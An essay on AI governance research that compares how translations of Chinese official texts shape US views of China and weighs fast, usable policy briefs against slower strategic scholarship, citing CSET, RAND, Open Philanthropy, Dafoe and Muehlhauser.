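Interpret prints the Chinese under each English paragraph, so readers can check individual sentences for mistakes. Xi (2020) called for making international production chains more dependent on China in the speech *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*. Interpret's English says the purpose is to build deterrents "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". The Chinese more naturally means that China should be able to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies, and to retaliate if they do. Xi wants leverage on either reading, but the English presents a threat to retaliate as a plan to cut off supplies to others.

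CSET presents the same speech as more defensive, an attempt to dissuade other countries from trade wars with China. The opening paragraphs in the two archives are identical, including an error that has Xi presiding over "many meanings" instead of "many meetings." Evidently one archive copied its English from the other, or both used the same translator. Sharing a translation saves work, but it means analysts can't treat the matching wording as two independent translations.

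An analyst could wait for Beijing's own English translation, but it can be slow to appear. *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal, published the speech in autumn 2020, and CSET seems to have translated it that November. *Qiushi*'s English edition published its version, Xi (2021), in mid-January.

### A disputed phrase in a speech by Xi Jinping

In November 2020 the State Department's Policy Planning Staff published *The Elements of the China Challenge*, which argued that China wants to remake the world order and dominate it. Its first major quotation came from a 2013 speech by Xi, part of which *Qiushi* printed in 2019. In the State Department's English, Xi urges the Party to prepare for "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position". Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, cited the same words in arguing that the debate about China's long-term intentions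 was growing stale.

The State Department translated Xi's phrase as a sequence that ends in dominance. In *Translation Matters*, Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China, argues that Xi probably didn't mean this. He translates the phrase literally as "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". The Chinese separates the three parts with a punctuation mark used for items in a list, but the State Department made one part lead to the next and moved "future" from the end to the beginning. The word *youshi* can mean "dominant position" in some contexts, but it also means "advantage", as in "competitive advantage".

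Johnston then looked at how Chinese writers use the phrase. It appears in articles about high technology in Hunan province, students' education and the faults of lazy young officials. On the website of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, he found it 24 times, mostly as encouragement to overcome a problem. Only one of 381 articles about Xi's diplomatic thought in a large Chinese database used it. Some writers, including Xi, put "advantage" before "initiative", which makes little sense if each win is supposed to lead to the next.

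Johnston also examined the words just before the phrase, about "building a socialism that is superior to capitalism". The State Department took them as a sign that China wants to spread its system around the world. Johnston traced them to Deng Xiaoping, who said in 1987 that a superior socialism first had to eliminate poverty in China. In the 2013 speech, Xi used them while urging the Party to handle China's own affairs well.

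Johnston is convincing about the phrase, because a slogan that provincial governments and schools use for their own goals cannot by itself reveal a plan for world domination. But China might still have such a plan. Johnston says that internal Party documents could support the State Department's version, although he knows of none.

In a 2026 exchange of letters with the political scientists Kang, Wong and Chan, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall also argued that focusing on word frequency can miss crucial evidence. ChinaMed (2026) reports that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name will not find the attacks. This is a problem for anyone who infers goodwill from the absence of a word. It matters less for Johnston's main argument, which depends on what the phrase means where it does appear.

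Johnston suggests that experts who don't know the author's identity should review important translations before publication, much as journal articles are reviewed. He also proposes a wiki where specialists could comment on translations, and recommends that authors add notes listing alternative translations and explaining their choice. These notes would take almost no effort, and one in the 2020 report would have shown readers that "advantage" was a possible translation.

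Interpret published Johnston's article, although Brands sits on its advisory board.

### When the official English is softer than the Chinese

Johnston points out that Chinese state publications usually use "advantage" when translating the phrase. But the Chinese government's own translations are not a reliable standard. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, Sabine Mokry, then a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, compared passages from 91 Chinese foreign policy speeches and documents issued between 2013 and 2019 with their official English versions. Mokry chose passages about the government's view of the world, its goals and its means of achieving them.

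She sorted the differences into three types. A minor difference does not change the meaning, as when "international situation" becomes "world". A difference in degree means that one version makes the same point more strongly than the other. A substantive difference changes the meaning. More than half of the documents differed from their English versions, and almost half had at least one difference in degree or substance.

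Mokry judged that 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree changed the intentions that China was signalling. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version expressed more ambition at odds with existing international rules. For example, in the Chinese version of a 2017 report to the Party Congress, the government intends to accelerate the transformation of global governance, while in the English version it has encouraged its evolution.

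Some of Mokry's classifications are debatable. The Chinese text of a 2019 policy paper describes the United Nations as the core of the "current" global governance system, but the English leaves out "current". Mokry counts this difference as substantive, presumably because "current" implies that the system may not last, but another researcher might call it minor. She also found no differences in most of the domestic speeches by Xi and China's foreign ministers, so the official English is sometimes reliable. However, she found at least one difference in every report to a Party Congress, and these are the most authoritative documents.

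The University of Technology Sydney's analysis (UTS 2022) also rates the Chinese foreign ministry's translations as uneven, and notes that they often come from edited paraphrases of what leaders said. In January 2025 an idiom caused confusion between the Chinese and US governments. According to the ministry's Chinese account of a phone call, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Secretary of State Marco Rubio *hao zi wei zhi*, which as a warning means roughly that he had better behave or face the consequences. The official English translation was "I hope you will act accordingly". Rubio later denied that Wang Yi had warned him, as the journalist Orange Wang recounts in *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, published in Pearls and Irritations.

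The State Department's translation made Xi's phrase sound more aggressive than it probably was, while the Chinese government's own English translations, which Mokry studied, often make China sound milder. An analyst who distrusts American translators and relies on these instead may therefore be misled in the other direction.

### RAND's withdrawn study of hawkish translations

In October 2025 RAND's *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* took Johnston's kind of criticism much further. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues asked whether the United States and China could agree on limits to their competition. Seeking such limits would be pointless if Chinese sources proved that Beijing was set on global dominance, so they rechecked the sources cited by well-known China experts, including Rush Doshi, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national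 security adviser in Trump's first term.

RAND disputed four translations or interpretations:

| Chinese term | Version that RAND criticises | RAND's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| *xianshouqi* (Hu Jintao, 2009) | "offensive moves" (Doshi) | "preemptive moves" or "taking the initiative" |
| *jianrui* (Xi, 2012) | "sharp", understood as violent (Pottinger and co-authors) | "intense" or "pointed" |
| *zhuanzheng gongju* (Xi, 2012) | "tools of dictatorship" (Pottinger and co-authors) | "tools of executive power and control" |
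| *fabao* (Mao and later leaders) | "magic weapon" (Pottinger) | an essential and effective method or tool |

RAND makes a good case that Xi was talking about ideological competition when he said that the struggle with Western countries would sometimes be very sharp (*jianrui*). Pottinger and his co-authors argued that a Chinese military textbook had taken the word to mean violent, because the book's next statement was about using war to protect national interests. RAND replies that Xi went on to ask officials for vigilance and determination. The textbook may show how some officers understand Xi, but it doesn't prove what he meant.

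The objection to "offensive moves" is weaker. *Xianshouqi* comes from board games, where it refers to the player who moves first and so has the initiative. RAND concedes that this player is in the offensive position. "Taking the initiative" sounds less threatening than Doshi's version, but "preemptive moves" hardly does, since in English a preemptive strike is an attack.

RAND overcorrects on the other two terms. It argues that *zhuanzheng* does not contain the ordinary Chinese word for dictatorship, but accepts in a footnote that "dictatorship" is a common translation, as in "people's democratic dictatorship", a phrase in China's constitution. RAND is right that Xi was drawing a lesson from the fall of the Soviet Union, not calling himself a dictator. But the established English term is still the better translation, and an analyst can explain the context alongside it.

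RAND objects to translating *fabao* as "magic weapon", but its own footnotes twice translate the word that way in the titles of Chinese articles. RAND says the literal meaning is "magic treasure", with no character for "weapon", and that Xi used the word for Deng's economic reforms. "Magic weapon" may sound sinister in English, but Pottinger did not invent the phrase to make China look worse.

RAND also complains that analysts take remarks out of context, which is a separate problem from translation. In one of its examples, China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, reportedly said at a regional meeting in 2010 that China is a big country and other countries are small. Nadège Rolland, another of the experts, used the remark in an argument about China's need for strategic space. RAND notes that Yang was reacting angrily after twelve countries had raised the South China Sea dispute. RAND accepts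 that the remark could still be sincere, but a remark made in anger is poor evidence of a plan.

RAND accepts that China has become more assertive and wants influence at America's expense. It argues only that the texts leave more room for compromise than people often suppose. Doshi himself favours talks to reduce the risk of escalation, so he and RAND disagree less about policy than the dispute over Hu's wording suggests.

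Chinese translators welcomed the criticism. Orange Wang quotes a social media channel as saying that few Western scholars have truly mastered Chinese, though the channel is hardly neutral, since it is written mainly by a translator at the state-run China International Communications Group. Wang also describes a more serious case than most of RAND's, from a 2024 article by Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House committee on competition with China. They quoted Xi as telling Vladimir Putin that changes unseen for a century were under way and that "we are the ones driving these changes together". Wang thinks that in the footage Xi was closer to suggesting that the two should work together to promote something, but the clip is short and it is unclear what he was referring to.

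Some people online took the study as a sign that the American establishment was changing its mind about China, but The Japan Times (2025) rejected that reading.

RAND promoted the study in its newsletter on 16 October 2025 but later took the study down. By July 2026 RAND listed it only as "withdrawn for further review". RAND's general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, says this happens in exceedingly rare cases, either to uphold research standards or for other reasons that make a product unsuitable for circulation. Neither page says which reason applies here. A commentator in The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy* blames an outcry over the study's advice on Taiwan. If so, the withdrawal had nothing to do with the Chinese terms. It should not count for or against RAND's translations, which anyone who reads Chinese can still judge from copies of the study.

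### What machine translation leaves to people

Machine translation can already catch many of the problems Mokry found. She compared the government's English versions of official Chinese texts with translations from Google Translate and DeepL. Both tools caught every difference in degree. Google Translate caught 94.7% of the substantive differences, and DeepL caught 97.4%. The only one both missed was in a policy paper that called China a "great power" in Chinese and merely a "country" in English. The tools have improved greatly since Mokry ran this test years ago.

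With machine translation, an official no longer needs to wait for a think tank to find out roughly what a public Chinese document contains. CSET took 19 months to translate the draft on training data, and a machine could have produced a usable version in minutes. Chinese research is also becoming easier to read. *Evolutionary Analysis of Foreign Technology Export Controls and Response Strategies* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how the United States, Europe and Japan have changed their controls on technology exports, a subject of obvious interest to the Commerce Department. A website offers the paper in English, labelled as an "AI translation".

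A fluent translation can still get an important qualification wrong. In *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, Ding translated an essay by a professional translator who had tested an English sentence about "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced Chinese that meant there was some evidence of this. The translator points out that in an academic paper, the phrase means the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. This kind of mistake is dangerous in a policy brief because the Chinese reads smoothly and gives readers no reason to suspect an error. Newer models may well translate this sentence correctly.

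The same translator compares AI to a fast-food chain and the best human translators to Michelin-starred chefs, who will serve only the most demanding customers. Ding, who now teaches at George Washington University and still writes ChinAI, prefers to compare his own translations to noodle soup from a small local shop.

In *Lost in translation*, Stefan Messingschlager, a historian of modern China, thinks language was never the main obstacle to understanding Beijing. He points out that Western governments employ plenty of Mandarin speakers and still misread it. When Xi began a campaign for "common prosperity" in 2021, Western headlines announced a return to Maoism, although Chinese officials insisted that the policy was not egalitarianism and would not rob the rich. The English translation of the slogan was fine, but people guessed wrong about what the Party would do. Messingschlager concludes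 that governments need independent scholars who know the history. His claim that algorithms "flatten meaning" is less convincing, because he offers no test of it, and a current model can explain a slogan's history if asked.

Historical allusions are a harder case. In June 2026 War on the Rocks discussed a Chinese think tank's report built around a "strategic stalemate". The English translation is accurate, but Mao used the same term in 1938 for the middle phase of a long war in which a weaker power outlasts a stronger one. The article treats this meaning as unmistakable to any Chinese policy reader. That may be right, but the State Department was just as sure it had found a hidden meaning in Xi's slogan. An analyst would want to follow Johnston's method and check how other Chinese writers use the term. A language model with access to a Chinese database could now do most of the searching,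 but someone still has to decide whether the question is worth asking and how much evidence is enough.

No translation tool, however good, helps with documents that Beijing holds back, such as the final standard on training data.

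## The case for writing what officials can use

Briefs, data tools and translations take a lot of staff time that researchers worried about catastrophe from AI could spend on other things. CSET's founders and its funder chose these products because they expected that officials would soon make important decisions about AI and would have too little good analysis to make them well.

### Matheny's argument about supply and demand

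Matheny told Georgetown University in 2019 that demand for AI policy analysis had "grown much faster than the supply". Policymakers had become steadily more interested over the previous four years, he said, and think tanks had struggled to keep up. He therefore wanted CSET to work only on AI for its first two years. He also said he had often lacked analysis when he was in government because he was short of time, because he couldn't reach the right experts, or because the technologists and the analysts worked too far apart.

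Toner described the same shortage to Wiblin and Harris. Officials cover many subjects, and on technical ones they find it hard to tell good analysis from oversimplified clichés. She had recently testified to a commission that Congress set up to study the risks of dealing with China. Her main worry was that such bodies think a country can keep AI inside its borders, like a rocket, although researchers were putting almost all their advances online. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" to see whether a sentence still makes sense. A plan to stop advanced statistics from leaving the country, for example, immediately sounds hopeless. The commission had sent her questions beforehand, and they were so close to CSET's existing projects that she took her answers from colleagues' draft reports.

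Matheny's claim is a well-placed insider's judgement. He gave no figures for demand or supply, and he was promoting a new centre that would fill the gap. Later work at other think tanks gives the claim some support. Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that RAND now had a huge programme on emerging technology and that CSIS was doing more translations and data visualisation, as CSET had from the start. But CSET's own growth partly reflects what donors want officials to read, because donors pay for its work.

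### The Soviet weapons study of 1991

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a blog post from around the end of 2020, opens with the story that inspired this kind of grant. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at its nuclear facilities. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter of Harvard and his colleagues wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission* for the task force, a study of how Moscow might lose control of its weapons.

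Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, already wanted to help the Soviets secure them. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, had proposed a $1 billion package that also included humanitarian aid. Congress was in no mood to help Moscow, and they withdrew the proposal in mid-November. The next few weeks went very differently:

- On 19 November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Richard Lugar, an influential Republican senator. Carter and three Senate aides stayed behind afterwards to draft a bill.
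- On 21 November Carter repeated the briefing at a breakfast for a larger group of senators from both parties. Harvard released the study the same day.
- Within about a week the Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

The Nunn-Lugar Act, as it is now known, paid for American help in dismantling and guarding the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Nunn told a White House forum in 1995 that Carter's report had an "astounding effect".

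Supporters of usable research can cite the timing of Carter's study. His team had spent six months on it, so it was ready when the first bill failed and Congress had only days left before its recess. The Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’* reported Carter's argument that haste was needed because, without American help, the Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year and would take seven years to dismantle the 15,000 in question.

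By then Carter was also writing for Nunn, who could attach a bill to defence legislation, and Lugar, who could bring Republican votes. The study ended by proposing that the United States create an assistance programme, and Senate aides could start turning the proposal into law the same day.

### How far the example goes

In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study on Open Philanthropy's website, Soskis (2013) examines how much credit the foundations deserve. The failed bill works as a rough control, since the same Congress rejected it and accepted a similar one within weeks, with Carter's briefings in between. But the second bill also had a Republican sponsor and left out the emergency food shipments, and the senators presented it as a matter of national security. Four Soviet visitors, including a deputy minister of atomic energy, had also come to Washington that autumn to ask for help, and Lugar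 later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law.

Nunn knew about the danger long before the study. When he visited Germany in 1975, a guard at an American nuclear site slipped him a note and later told him how badly protected the weapons were. By the time Carter arrived in November 1991, Nunn's and Lugar's aides were already working on a similar scheme. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed such a law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. That seems right, and a delay of even a few months could have been dangerous while the Soviet state was collapsing. But Soskis had not yet read the study and left open how much of the law came from it.

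The episode also supports the case for expertise more than the case for short documents. Carter's study was long and detailed, and he won the senators over in person. Carnegie had been paying for research on nuclear war since 1983 and for meetings where experts got to know politicians, including Nunn and Lugar. A former member of the Harvard team recalled that Carter didn't go into the first meeting intending to pitch a particular programme. This person thought that Congress might have had nothing to put in a bill without the research, that the researchers could never have made law without the senators, and that the two groups might never have connected without those earlier relationships.

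Open Philanthropy says in a note to the blog post that the story shows only that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. It adds that AI's dangers need not resemble those of stray nuclear weapons, and that it might never fund anything as effective. It calls its approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. One famous success cannot show how often this works, because the timely, well-argued reports that senators ignored have been forgotten.

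### Why the data has to come before the question

Most decisions about AI are less dramatic than the one in 1991, but they have deadlines too. In *CSET*, an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, Dewey Murdick, who ran the centre at the time, gives these deadlines as the main reason to have a data team. An official who has to explain a mistake to Congress would much rather say "we looked at the trends" than "we were winging it". But collecting data and putting it into usable form takes years, so it is too late to start once a question comes up, and few agencies or think tanks have made the investment.

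Murdick also thinks the same finding can be welcome one year and unwelcome the next. A Pentagon programme manager who is planning a project wants to hear everything about foreign threats. Once the project is under way, a report that a nearly finished component won't work against those threats means delays, extra costs and perhaps a lost promotion. Good managers listen anyway, he says, but it is hard. This is a strong argument for getting evidence to people early, because even better research will not help much once they have committed to a plan.

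Research for officials can be slow and expensive to produce. CSET gave one researcher, Saif Khan, several years to study how companies make computer chips. He found that the crucial manufacturing equipment all came from democratic countries, which could therefore slow China's progress by restricting access to the equipment. This idea became important in the debate over export controls. Murdick credits Khan, a former patent attorney, with learning which powers officials had and what kind of information they could use. Schneider estimates that some CSET reports cost more than $750,000, compared with the $100,000 to $200,000 common at other think tanks.

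Toner gives newcomers similar advice. Officials get frustrated when an outsider announces what "the State Department should" do without knowing how it makes decisions. A researcher needs to know who has to approve a proposal and what each of them wants. A member of Congress, among other things, wants to be re-elected. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment abroad, CSET asked how the administration would carry them out, what data it had and what data it would need.

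Even a very simple product can meet this kind of need. CSET published an explainer on the differences between generative AI, large language models and foundation models. According to Toner, an agency choosing terms for an influential policy document said the explainer directly affected its choice. She doesn't name the agency, so outsiders can't check what changed.

RAND's history supports this view only in part. In *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, another interview with Schneider, Matheny, now RAND's president, recalls asking the strategist Andrew Marshall which of RAND's methods had mattered most. Matheny suggested deterrence theory and game theory, among others, but Marshall chose war games because they made decision-makers realise that their assumptions were unrealistic. War games seldom lead to a paper on research methods, so an academic would get little credit for them. But when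 Wiblin asked Toner for a past success that CSET could learn from, she chose RAND's early thinking about nuclear deterrence. That was deep theoretical work, which she expected to account for little of CSET's value.

### How factual work earns trust

An official in a crisis will probably call someone whose work has already proved reliable. CSET's leaders therefore try to keep its research separate from any campaign. Murdick wanted readers to trust that the research was "not coming with a bent". During his time there, CSET took no money from governments or companies, and Open Philanthropy had no editorial control and did not review hiring. Toner told CSET in 2025 that the centre has no house view, so its researchers can disagree with one another even on the most contentious issues.

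Schneider was not fully convinced by the separation from the funder, because one donor was providing most of the money. His doubt is reasonable, since researchers can learn what a donor likes without receiving instructions, and a think tank with dozens of donors risks less by annoying one of them.

Matheny thinks RAND has kept its credibility with both parties because people see its staff as "a set of nerds" who want to get the facts right. Most of RAND's questions come from civil servants, who stay when a new president takes over and some of whom have spent 20 years on the same problem. RAND reaches its own answers to the questions its government sponsors choose. Matheny estimates that it persuades the sponsor to accept a better question perhaps a third of the time, so the original question usually stands. If he is right, researchers who serve officials can challenge those officials' assumptions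 once they have earned enough trust.

### Whether data can serve everyone

Translations and datasets should be useful to people who disagree about policy. An official who wants tighter controls on China and one who thinks the controls are failing can both use the same records of Chinese military purchases. Toner says anyone who cares about results needs to know what is happening in the world, or their policies may backfire. She adds that officials like CSET's work partly because it is public, so they can send a colleague a link, whereas their own agencies' reports are often classified.

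There is also an economic argument for having a donor pay. Murdick says a Pentagon planner would find the Map of Science very useful, but too few such people exist for a company to spend millions building it.

Toner said in 2019 that much of CSET's early work was about competition between the United States and China because officials were asking about it. Yet Open Philanthropy had made the grant partly because it thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and feared that pursuing it single-mindedly would make accidents and arms races more likely. The choice of what to count matters, because even an accurate chart of which country leads in AI may encourage officials to think mainly about staying ahead. CSET also planned work on accidents and miscalculation, but a centre that follows demand will tend to produce more of what officials already ask for.

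Murdick replies that people can "screw up AI" now as well as in the long term, and that correcting myths and setting out clear next steps today will help avoid later dangers. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a near-term correction that reduced a long-term risk.

### What the funder hoped for and feared

In 2019, Open Philanthropy expected calls for government action to become more frequent if AI kept improving quickly. It thought large funding decisions or new regulations could then do great good or harm, depending on details nobody could yet foresee, so it wanted well-informed advisers in place beforehand. Meanwhile, it paid the Oxford researchers to work out which policies would help in the long run.

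Open Philanthropy also recorded several doubts about the grant. CSET depended heavily on Matheny and, as a new organisation, would probably meet unforeseen problems. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were so speculative that useful advice might not yet be possible. CSET might also do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security issue and bringing on regulation too early. Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to communicate carefully, but that depended on how its staff behaved.

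There is now less reason to doubt that researchers can give officials useful advice. Toner said in 2025 that researchers once had to choose between studying concrete questions about simple AI systems and speculating abstractly about advanced ones, but can now often do concrete work on fairly advanced systems.

The worry about regulation is harder to settle, because it is a case of what Open Philanthropy calls "sign uncertainty": not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy illustrates the cost of such doubt with two imaginary grants of $1 million each:

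| | Chance of no effect | Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units |
| Second grant | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units |

Both grants are equally likely to succeed, but the second is worth half as much because some of its failures do damage. A paper that nobody reads wastes only money, like the first grant's failures. A persuasive brief that recommends the wrong policy can do harm, and the easier it is to use, the more harm it can do.

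CSET's founders are right only if three things are true. Officials must have made some decisions differently, or sooner, because of this kind of work, and not just been grateful for it. The work must also be accurate, because officials who don't have time to study a subject can't check a brief about it either. Finally, the decisions must make things go better when much more powerful AI arrives, which is the hardest of the three to show.

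## The case for slower scholarship and long-run strategic research

An accurate brief that reaches the right official in time can still make a catastrophe more likely if it recommends the wrong policy. Allan Dafoe and Luke Muehlhauser, who both helped to build the field, wrote about this kind of problem. Dafoe argued in 2020 that research matters mainly for the experts it produces. Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, argued in 2021 that nobody knew which policies were worth pursuing. Both arguments favour giving some people years to think, though neither man drew quite that conclusion.

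### Dafoe's two models of research

In a September 2020 essay, Dafoe argues that research has its effect in two stages. It first produces "assets", and later someone such as a general, diplomat, activist or company head uses them to make an important decision. Assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared view of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and contacts that get those advisers a hearing.

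Dafoe uses the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. He thinks this view suits applied work on a well-defined problem, such as developing a Covid-19 vaccine. He suspects it is popular partly because researchers have to give funders a concrete account of what a grant will achieve, and because their careers depend on publications.

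Dafoe prefers a "field-building model". He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product:

- People from other disciplines bring their expertise to AI.
- Researchers become more competent by doing the work.
- People with thoughtful views on long-term risks gain authority and prestige.
- The network of researchers grows and can take in more newcomers.
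- Junior researchers get training, credentials and jobs.

For technical research on AI safety, he gives the written product more weight, but still less than half.

The 80% figure is a guess, and Dafoe gives no method for it. He was running a centre that trained researchers, so the model made his own work look more valuable. The figure is also hard to check, because nobody can yet say how much a trained adviser will help in a crisis that hasn't happened. But the general idea is plausible, since someone who spends three years on arms control will know far more than fits in a paper.

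Even so, Dafoe thinks it may be best to concentrate on writing good papers. He compares this to government funding of basic science, where agencies award grants mostly on the merits of the research, but much of the public benefit comes from trained people, professional networks and new companies. Similarly, researchers at a centre learn their subject by writing good papers, and the papers let outsiders see who has learned it. If the centre pursued prestige directly instead, it would soon have little to base that prestige on.

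In a footnote, Dafoe says written answers become more valuable as a problem gets clearer and more urgent, with drafting the constitution of an important new institution as the extreme case. By that standard, written answers probably account for more of the research's value than they did in 2020, because Congress is now considering bills on advanced AI and needs people who can say what the clauses should be.

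### What planning is good for

Dafoe's main example is international control of AI. He predicts that any blueprint written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", but thinks people learn a lot by trying to write one. He says he has learned a great deal about the problem, and that he would find this knowledge hard to write down but could use it when a particular situation arose.

He compares this with nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his writing helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that avoiding an arms race would require global control. But when governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details Wells could not have known, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, drew on the technical brilliance of scientists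 such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, nearly scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who had to argue for it, distorted it and did so badly.

Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt to events and have trusted access to people in power. The example only partly supports him. The plan failed even with Oppenheimer's help, so expertise may be necessary in such a negotiation but wasn't sufficient in this one.

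Policy briefs are less suited to one kind of risk that Dafoe's essay describes. Most discussions of AI risk are about misuse or accidents, where some person or group could have prevented the harm. Dafoe adds "structural risks", such as those from the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, a new kind of offensive warfare and climate change, though no individual or group was clearly to blame. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence or concentrate wealth without anyone intending it. A good brief recommends specific actions to a particular agency, as Remler's does on Chinese AI. This is much harder when nobody is responsible for the problem, so a field that produced only briefs would probably pay too little attention to structural risks.

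### The search for strategic clarity

An intermediate goal is a policy result, such as tighter regulation, that people pursue because they think it will improve the eventual outcome of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy said in its 2020 blog post that it had no concrete list of intermediate goals it favoured, because its expectations were still changing too much. It wasn't even sure whether faster AI development would be better. Faster development might make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, but it might also leave too little time to make the technology safe.

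Muehlhauser was blunter the following July in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), posted on the EA Forum. Longtermists give great moral weight to how the far future turns out. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with the most experienced people in AI governance, and he found very little agreement about whether faster or slower progress would be safer, what the most likely route to catastrophe was, or whether anyone could make a broadly superhuman system of the current type reliably share human values. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because more people now had enough experience to hold a view.

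Muehlhauser wrote that the field lacked "strategic clarity", meaning well-founded knowledge of which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Such clarity doesn't require consensus, since a funder with good evidence could act even if others disagreed, but he took the disagreement as a sign that nobody's evidence was good enough.

He also couldn't easily pay universities to fix this. Researchers who weren't thinking about the far future would usually approach a question from a different angle, so he found it hard to define projects for them that would help. He guessed that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of them had the right skills.

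Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had drawn a stronger conclusion in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He thought that, apart from a few safe recommendations, concrete policy work should wait for what he called "disentanglement research", which breaks huge, vague questions into ones that other people can study. At the time, he could not say whether the government should spend more on AI research or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He warned that it is hard to pass the opposite of a law you recently lobbied for, and that an arms race is easier to start than to stop.

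Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". His Brookings author page, *Carrick Flynn*, lists him as a research fellow at CSET, so he evidently went to Washington before the strategic questions were settled.

### What sign uncertainty does to a persuasive brief

In Open Philanthropy's example of two $1 million grants, a 20% chance of harm cuts the expected benefit from 40 units to 20. Each unit then costs $50,000 instead of $25,000, which may be too much for a funder that could spend the money elsewhere.

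It helps to separate two things that the riskier grant combines. It has a 60% chance of achieving its goal, and if it does, the result is 100 units of benefit or 100 units of harm, with benefit twice as likely. If s is the chance of success and g is the chance that the goal is a good one, then

expected benefit = 100 × s × (2g − 1).

With s = 0.6 and g = 2/3, this gives 20 units again. Other values give the following results:

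| Chance that the goal is good | 30% chance of success | 60% chance of success | 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 67% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −6 | −12 | −18 |

Clear writing, good timing and contacts in Congress make a policy brief more likely to succeed. But if the brief's goal is as likely to be bad as good, its expected value is zero, however persuasive it is.

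Suppose strategic research settled whether the goal was good before anyone spent the $1 million. The funder would refuse the grant in the one case out of three where the goal was bad, and could expect 60 units in the other two. The average would be 40 units, twice the original figure, and the answer would also help everyone else working on the same goal.

But research that only shifts opinion a little may be worth nothing. If it lowered a funder's estimate of the chance that the goal is good from 67% to 60%, the expected benefit would fall from 20 units to 12, and a funder that required only a positive expected benefit would still make the same grant. The calculation also treats a policy as either good or bad, when most have mixed effects.

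### Questions that already contain a goal

Officials usually take the goal for granted when they ask a question. Someone who asks how to keep American chips from the Chinese military has already decided that this is worth doing, and a researcher can answer well without asking whether it makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how governments use research, described this pattern in 1979. In her "problem-solving model", researchers start from an agreed problem and look for evidence to guide a decision. According to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she pointed out that the model assumes "a consensus on goals". Muehlhauser had found hardly any such consensus in AI governance.

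This is a reason to worry about short briefs in particular. CSET's handout on *Silicon Twist*, for example, left out the executive summary's doubt about whether the United States should act at all. That doubt was the summary's most strategic point, but also the least useful to an aide drafting a bill.

Muehlhauser's views show how quickly a policy goal can go from seeming helpful to seeming harmful. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and government funding for AI research. By then he weakly expected both to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

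He thought high-skilled immigration might be an exception, since it moves talented people between countries but does not create more of them. But he was unsure, because those people might speed up AI more in the United States than they would have elsewhere. CSET's early work on visas and green cards dealt with this kind of immigration. He had handled CSET's grant, but he could not say with confidence that more skilled immigration would make advanced AI safer.

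Export controls raise the same difficulty. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, sees "significant sign-uncertainty" in policies that strengthen America's position against China. A bigger American lead could allow more caution and push China towards a deal to slow down, but it could also make the United States less interested in a deal. Chip controls may also encourage smuggling, which would make any agreement harder to verify. Few people in Washington would start a brief on export controls by asking whether an American lead is desirable.

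Slow research can influence officials without answering their questions. Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with education policy, cites an earlier article in which Weiss argued that officials use research less to find solutions than to "orient themselves to problems". If that is right, a scholar who changes how officials understand the race with China may affect the questions they ask several years later, though it would be very hard to trace that change to any one paper.

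### Why more research may not bring clarity

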